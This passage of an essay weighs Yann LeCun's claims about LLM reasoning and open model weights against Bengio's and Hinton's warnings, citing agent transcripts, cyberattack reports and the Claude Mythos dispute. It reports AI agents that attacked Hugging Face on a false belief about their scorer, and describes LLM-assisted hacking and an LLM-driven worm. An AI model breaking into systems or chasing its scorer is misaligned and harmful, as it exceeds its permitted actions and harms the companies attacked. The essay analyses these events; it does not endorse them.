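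The Hugging Face transcripts show this kind of repair in practice. Many ran to millions of tokens, and the agents made plenty of mistakes. Some agents set off false alarms in their own experiments, then posted corrections. When another predicted a wave of system restarts on little evidence, others soon showed it was wrong. Some errors could not be repaired. One agent volunteered for a risky test and never returned, but the rest then warned one another not to repeat it.

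These runs also contradict LeCun's July 2025 claim, reported by Digital Watch, that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation for every response, however complex the question, and cannot think at length about hard problems. A year later, some of OpenAI's agents had budgets large enough to work for days.

Mathematics is a harder test, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, writing full proofs in ordinary language. In software, the strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Neither result would be possible if errors accumulated at anything like the rate in LeCun's example and stayed uncorrected.

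### Pure LLMs and other exceptions

LeCun's answer to such results, as he told Manyika, is that a pure LLM does no search, and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". He deserves some credit, because he has argued that machines need search to reason, and adding it did make them better at reasoning. But he also told Manyika that the search should happen in an abstract space instead of in language, and the Olympiad systems did well while working in language.

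He also uses the term LLM more broadly when he criticises the industry. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars expecting LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". Much of that money pays for systems that reason at length and check their work. LeCun can't fairly count these systems as LLMs when he predicts failure and exclude them when they succeed. If his forecast covers only pure LLMs, it may well be true, but it doesn't apply to the systems that companies are building.

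박 reports that LeCun made a different concession in Seoul, saying that current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. LeCun had given Manyika a good reason to single out these two fields. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own work and learn from the result, whereas in most other fields a person has to judge the work.

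This explanation weakens his reassurance about safety, because hacking has the same property. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and the agent usually finds out at once. So a system can be good at something dangerous while lacking much of what LeCun means by intelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, didn't need to understand how objects move on a table.

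His statements about reasoning have softened too. In the 2024 interview he said that LLMs "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan", or can do so only in a very primitive way. By 2026, according to Capacity, he said that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning". The transcripts support the later wording better, because they show agents planning, though often badly. One of OpenAI's agents sent the others hundreds of assignments, divided among several lines of work. Another dropped an experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of failing its task. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and the whole project rested on a false belief about the scorer.

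### Dates for human-level AI

LeCun still thinks LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, and Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated this view at Davos in January. His dates for human-level AI are less clear. Digital Watch reports that in July 2025 he thought it could arrive within five to ten years, probably through designs other than LLMs. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) summarises his talk at a summit in Delhi seven months later, where he said he expected machines to surpass human intelligence gradually, over decades. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when asked at the same summit whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he replied "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime.

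These statements can all be true, since matching people and surpassing them in everything are different milestones. None of the dates has passed, so nobody can judge the forecasts yet. Like LeCun, many others underestimated the pace of progress. Bengio has admitted that he did, but he drew the opposite conclusion about risk. LeCun treats slow progress as part of the safety case because it gives engineers time to learn from mistakes.

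LeCun's 2025 estimate leaves less time than that argument suggests. He estimated in an interview that human-level AI would arrive between 2030 and 2035, and said that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem". Engineers would have four to nine years from 2026 to solve it, while the agents in daily use remained the kind he calls intrinsically unsafe.

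## Whether publishing model weights is safe

LeCun calls today's LLMs intrinsically unsafe, but he argues for open weights, meaning that companies publish a trained model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Bengio and Hinton object that a developer can never take a model back after publishing it, no matter what people later find it can do.

### Shared control and the printing press

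*On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes LeCun's keynote at that year's UN Open Source Week. LeCun said that people already ask an AI instead of going to a library, and that he expects them soon to carry assistants that hear and see whatever they do. He argued that if a handful of companies in the US and China own these assistants, their biases will influence almost everything people learn. Because no AI system is unbiased, he said, people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

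Most countries can't afford to train a leading model alone. LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train one model together. Each partner would keep its own data, train on its own computers and share only the resulting parameters. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to a particular language or culture. The project held its first workshop in May 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it can keep up with the big companies. LeCun is optimistic because open-source software displaced the proprietary systems that ran websites in the 1990s.

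LeCun also expects openness to speed up research. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026, he called closed source a fundamental flaw of American AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He had seen developers start building on Llama, Meta's family of open models, as soon as the company released it.

Just after the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, LeCun compared the block to banning the printing press to keep people ignorant. He said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." The block is good evidence for his argument about control, since no government could have stopped people from using weights they had already downloaded.

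The printing press comparison is less convincing as an argument about safety. A book can explain how to pick a lock, but the reader still has to pick it, whereas a model running as an agent can do the work itself. LeCun told the UN audience that the dangers of misuse are "very widely overstated". But he concedes that LLMs do well in two fields, and one of them is coding, the skill that matters most for hacking.

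### Recall, repair and defence

In his 2024 essay, Bengio accepted that publishing weights was probably doing more good than harm at the time, because it let academics study safety and the models did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He expected this to change as models improved. A company that finds a weakness in a closed model can repair it for every user at once, but it can't repair copies of a published model on other people's computers. Users can also train a published model further, which can remove its safeguards or bring out dangerous abilities.

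Bengio then disputed the argument that good AIs will defeat bad ones because there are more good people. This argument resembles LeCun's 2019 proposal to use a second machine to stop the first. Bengio replied that numbers don't help much if attack is easier than defence. His main example is a bioweapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once, while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Armies rarely use such weapons for fear of infecting their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

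Software is more favourable to defenders because they can repair it. As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model has a 90% chance of finding each one. Defenders who use the model first will find and repair about 90. Attackers who then run the same model will mostly find flaws that have already been repaired, though an equally good model that misses different flaws would find about nine of the remaining ten. But if both sides get the model on the same day and repairs take a month, attackers can exploit about 90 flaws during that month. It therefore matters who gets a model first, and a developer can't control that after publishing the weights.

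Hinton takes a harder line than Bengio. At a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024, he said that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he urged regulators to close off LLMs because bad actors could fine-tune them. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, published by the Nobel Prize organisation, he called releasing large models' weights "crazy" and said AI would soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid.

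The nuclear comparison leaves out the benefits of AI models, which can translate letters and repair software. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) describes a better comparison, which Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li offered at a conference in August 2026. She pointed out that physicists publish most of their research openly, while governments tightly control uranium. For AI, the practical problem is whether anyone can separate the dangerous part of a model from the rest.

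### The espionage report of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had intervened in a large cyberattack that used its Claude models and involved little human work. It had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, and LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has made much the same charge, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

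LeCun had some grounds for calling the study dubious. The technology news site The Stack quotes several security specialists who complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that such reports normally include so that other organisations can check their networks for the same attackers. Without these traces, outsiders could not verify much of the study. However, there was other evidence that attackers were using LLMs. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published a report, with such traces, on another group that it was highly confident had used them.

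The attackers in Anthropic's report, which LeCun doubted, used a closed model, Claude. This supports LeCun's position because a ban on open weights would not have stopped the attack, and Claude's guardrails did not stop it either. It also supports his critics, because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing and step in. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, no AI company could have watched them or cut them off, and there might have been no report.

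### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. It gave access only to a limited group of organisations so they could make repairs before attackers caught up. The security company AISLE claimed that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. LeCun replied on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," as TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports.

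The claim came from an experiment by AISLE's Stanislav Fort. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small models, most of them open. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found the flagship flaw, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. A 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD, was much harder. One open model worked out the whole attack, but another labeled the code robust.

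Fort acknowledges that he showed the models where to look and did not ask them to build a working attack from start to finish. After a reader's challenge, he gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Four of them usually reported a flaw that was no longer there, which makes the perfect detection score less impressive. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the sceptics are right about most cyber skills but overstate their case on finding and exploiting flaws, the skills Mythos is best known for.

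AISLE then ran small models across entire codebases. *System Over Model* reports that the models found the FreeBSD flaw again, this time without hand-picked code. AISLE has an interest in this result because it runs a security system that can use any company's models, but the follow-up still answers part of the objection.

If AISLE is entirely right, LeCun would have a good argument that restricting Mythos achieves little, because attackers can manage without it. But that would not show that the danger is small. Fort calls Anthropic's results "real", and if cheap open models can match them, anyone can use this ability unobserved and nobody can withdraw it, which is close to what Bengio had warned about.

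LeCun can draw reassurance from AISLE's claim only if defenders gain more than attackers. Fort argues that they do, because defenders can afford to run cheap models over all their code, and this will catch more bugs than an expensive model that checks only a few likely places. But attackers can run the same models, and they don't have to wait for anyone to install a patch.

The restriction on Mythos could only delay wider access to similar capabilities. Bengio estimated that month that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind American ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). By July the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's offerings, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). A bank can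 use a few months to repair its software, but the delay doesn't resolve what to do about the next open model.

### Misuse and defence in 2026

Attackers are now using open models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

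This supports Bengio's prediction of misuse, but so far not his fear of catastrophe. The resold access also means that the rise is not evidence against open weights alone. LeCun can fairly point out that the remedy is ordinary security work, but many organisations neglect that work, and cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target victims who were once too small. The attacks are also little evidence about biology, where people can't install a fix. Even in software, the next attacks may be less familiar. In August Hinton pointed to University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses an LLM to find new security flaws as it spreads.

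Moonshot tried to remove the danger before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking material about cyberattacks out of its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This is a sensible approach for an open model because users can't switch off a gap in its knowledge, though they can try to teach it what it missed. But the score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%, and the previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking into programs. If so, hacking is much harder to separate from useful knowledge than uranium is from physics papers.

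LeCun's best evidence comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models, attacked the company. Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made their developers limit what the models could do in cybersecurity. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company used Chinese open models instead.

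This does not mean that everyone should have the strongest models. Verified defenders could get closed models with fewer restrictions, which would have met Hugging Face's need without also helping its attackers. Platformer says an open model as capable as Mythos could plausibly help hackers more than defenders. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also disputes that broad access necessarily favours defence. But an exemption for defenders has to be in place before an attack begins, and Hugging Face did not have a working one in July.

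*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that some 235 companies signed a letter in favour of open weights that month. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, since attackers can breach or misuse them. But they conceded Bengio's central point: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control."

### The charge of self-interest

LeCun returned to Anthropic's motives on 22 November 2026, writing on X that Amodei had exaggerated the risks ever since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal", leaving Amodei in charge. Faisal (2026) notes in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that Anthropic had gone public the week before, and that every business that adopts an open model is one less customer for Claude.

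GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back the full model in 2019, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake news. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) recounts a test in which Cornell researchers scored the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, and a version half its size that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72. But Amodei's mistake about GPT-2 doesn't show that he is wrong about models that can find unknown flaws in operating systems.

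Amodei denies the charge. In July he wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, reports that Amodei wants mandatory safety testing, export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Platformer reports that Anthropic has also lobbied for restrictions on open models. Even neutral testing could favour companies with closed models, because a closed model can pass because of its safeguards, while testers have to assume that users will remove the safeguards from an open one. That would benefit Anthropic whether or not Amodei is sincere, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk.

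LeCun's statements about Amodei's motives are somewhat inconsistent. He told Forlini in October that Amodei was "completely deluded", which suggests that Amodei believes his own warnings. He also described talk of AI killing everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". People can sincerely believe what suits them, but LeCun offers no evidence that Amodei's warnings are calculated.

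LeCun also has interests at stake. He led AI research at Meta while it was promoting Llama, and AMI Labs, which TechCentral.ie describes as open source, competes with the LLM companies for money and attention. Nvidia, which backed the July letter, sells chips to people who run open models. Bengio and Hinton make the same objections as Amodei but have no closed model to sell. Motives are a reason to check anyone's evidence carefully, but they don't weaken Amodei's point that published weights cannot be recalled or LeCun's concern about a few companies controlling information.

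### Public oversight and controlled access

Bengio agrees with LeCun that concentrated power is a danger. The first firms Anthropic allowed to use Mythos were all American, and the Bank of England had to press for access on behalf of British banks. Bengio told Nolan that a few people at a private company should not be deciding "the fate of infrastructure for everyone else".

Bengio doubts that open weights would prevent power from being concentrated in a few organisations. The cost of training the most advanced models keeps rising, so few organisations will be able to build them, and those that can will hold great power even if they publish their models. Project Tapestry is meant to overcome this problem, but Bengio would rather put the builders under public control. He proposes a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, and company boards with members from outside the industry.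 He also suggests letting trusted researchers examine a model's code under technical controls that prevent them from taking a copy.

LeCun could answer that the American block on Fable and Mythos 5 shows what governments do with such control. Partly for this reason, Bengio wants international oversight, including an agreement with China. That looks difficult, because in July the US was considering sanctions on Chinese models and China threatened to retaliate. Controlled access for researchers would also do little to help a country that wants to adapt an assistant to its own language.

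Publishing only the models that pass a test for dangerous abilities would help such a country more. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own models, proposes a version of this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The paper accepts that release is irreversible, and proposes releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. LeCun's "Safety yes" is compatible with such a rule, but someone would have to decide how much ability is too much. He and Bengio would probably disagree about publishing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on a hacking test.
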